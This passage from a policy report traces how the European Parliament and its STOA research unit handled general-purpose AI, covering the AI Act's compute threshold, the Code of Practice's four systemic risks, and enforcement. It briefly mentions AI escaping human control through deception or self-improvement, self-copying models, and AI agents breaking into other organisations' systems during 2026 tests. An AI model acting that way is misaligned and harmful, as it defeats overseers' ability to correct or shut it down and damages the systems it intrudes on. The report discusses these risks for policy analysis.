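The Council still judged a model by what buyers might do with it. Parliament shifted attention to the model itself in its position, which it approved by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions. Its text also required "corrigibility", which AI safety researchers use to mean that a system lets people correct it or switch it off. Members may have meant only that errors should be fixable, and the word does not appear in the final rules for these models.

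In late 2023 France, Germany and Italy tried to replace binding rules for foundation models with codes that companies would write themselves. The compromise put light duties on the makers of all general-purpose models. Makers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, protect their models from theft, and evaluate them, including by attacking them to find weaknesses.

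The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetical operations. A common rule of thumb multiplies the number of parameters by the number of pieces of training text, and the result by six. For GPT-3 this gives

6 × 175 billion × 300 billion ≈ 3.2 × 10²³

or about a thirtieth of the threshold. The most general system in existence when Boucher finished his study would therefore have escaped the heavier duties. A model with 200 billion parameters and 10 trillion pieces of text would need 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations and be covered. The amount of computing is only a rough guide to what a model can do, so the Commission can also add a model below the line, and a company above it can argue that its model is harmless.

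A recital in the Act lists risks including chemical and biological weapons, attacks on computer systems, models that copy themselves, and "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". The last of these refers to alignment in Brundage's sense, not in the sense of Boucher's section on social values. Two years after treating fears of superintelligence as hypothetical, Parliament voted for a law that acknowledged a related risk.

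ChatGPT and the open letters of 2023 are the most likely explanation, because they persuaded many politicians that powerful general systems were close. The European Science-Media Hub's *STOA's key work on artificial intelligence in the European Parliament's legislative term* (2024) claims that STOA's work had been "feeding the discussions" on the Act. The Hub is a STOA project, and it gives no example of a provision that a study changed. The claim may be true of accountability or data protection, but it is less plausible for general-purpose models, on which STOA had published very little by the time negotiators dealt with them.

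Parliament's general way of talking about AI changed less than its laws. *How the European Parliament discussed Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a notice from the German research centre CAIS, reports that Anne Goldmann and Sandra Plümer studied the narratives in parliamentary documents from 2020 to 2024 and found them remarkably stable, even after the release of ChatGPT. A few negotiators can write new risks into a law while most of their colleagues continue to discuss AI as they did before.

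### The systemic risks in the Code of Practice

The Act gives little detail on how a company should assess systemic risk. Independent experts worked out the details in a Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Companies can choose to sign the code and use it to show that they comply with the Act. Those that don't sign have to show compliance another way.

A signatory first writes down how it will judge risk, including the levels at which it would stop or add safeguards. It then examines each model for four named risks and any others it can identify, tests what the model can do, and compares the results with those levels. If the risk is too high, the signatory must reduce it before releasing the model. It reports its reasoning to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, and keeps watching for incidents after release.

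This order suits a model with no fixed purpose better than the algorithmic impact assessment does, because a company following the Code starts from what the model can do, whether or not anyone wants that capability.

The table compares the four named risks with what STOA had published by 2022, as far as the studies described in earlier sections show.

| Risk named in the Code | STOA's coverage by 2022 | How well it would have prepared a member |
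|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | No account of AI helping someone to make one | Hardly at all |
| Loss of control | Boucher's two explainers, the ethics survey and Sartor's introduction | Fairly well on the idea; poorly on what to require of companies |
| Offensive use against computer systems | A sentence in Boucher's briefing; a Science-Media Hub article on AI and cyber threats in 2021 | A little |
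| Harmful manipulation | Three studies in 2019 and the deepfake study in 2021 | Well on propaganda; less well on models that persuade people in conversation |

STOA had covered manipulation best and weapons worst. The Code defines loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and names deception and self-improvement among the possible causes. Boucher had described both causes in a single paragraph, but he called the danger speculative, while the Code's signatories have to test for it in products they are about to sell.

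The comparison is slightly unfair to STOA, because the Code's drafters had seen three more years of progress and knew which dangers the leading companies were already testing for. That excuse is stronger for biological weapons than for cyberattacks, which the 2018 malicious use report had covered at length.

### Enforcement in 2026

The duties for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not fine anyone for breaking them until a year later. By early October 2026 the Commission had held that power for two months, which is too short for a difficult investigation. Makers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Act's rules for high-risk uses follow a separate timetable.

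The AI Office can ask a company for documents, test a model itself, demand changes and, if necessary, have the model withdrawn from the European market. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could pay up to €600 million. Withdrawal is a stronger threat than a fine of that size, which is enough to make a company take the documentation seriously but perhaps not enough to make it give up a large lead over a competitor.

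The Commission has also recruited a scientific panel of 60 independent experts. According to the Commission, they alert the AI Office to systemic risks and advise it on how to classify and evaluate models. Boucher's study discussed monitoring and audits in general terms but proposed nothing so specific for very capable AI.

Most of the leading American companies signed the Code. Meta refused, and Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. A more serious gap is that the Act applies mainly to models that companies offer in the EU, so it may not cover those they keep for their own use. The agents that broke into other organisations' systems in 2026 did so during tests. The Code also calls for signatories to assess risk during development, but its effect at that stage depends on whether they notice the danger and report it.

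### STOA and EPRS since 2022

EPRS responded quickly to ChatGPT, publishing a short note on general-purpose AI in March 2023 that was mostly about privacy, copyright, liability and disinformation. After the Act had passed, the European Parliamentary Research Service (2024) credited Parliament with shaping the rules on general-purpose models. The risks it named were discrimination, misinformation and violations of privacy. That passage did not mention that the Act also refers to biological weapons and loss of control.

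STOA turned to generative AI, which produces text, images or other material. *Generative AI and scientific development* (García Higuera, 2025) describes an April 2025 workshop where members, researchers and Commission officials discussed its use in science. The subject is somewhat relevant to general AI, since a system that can do research might help build its successor. But STOA presented the workshop as being about opportunities and challenges for scientists.

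The introduction to STOA's current web page on AI, *AI-related activities*, describes AI as a perfect example of the need for scientific foresight and says that policy-makers had long expected it to cause major disruption. It does not mention AGI, superintelligence, loss of control or the Centre. The Centre still appears in *European Parliament*, a profile from EPTA, the network of parliamentary technology assessment offices, and in an OECD biography of Marcus Scheuren. Scheuren ran the special committee's secretariat before he became head of STOA's unit.

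EPTA's profile also lists seven new projects by the network's members, none of them STOA's. One, from Germany, examines the potential and risks of AI agents.
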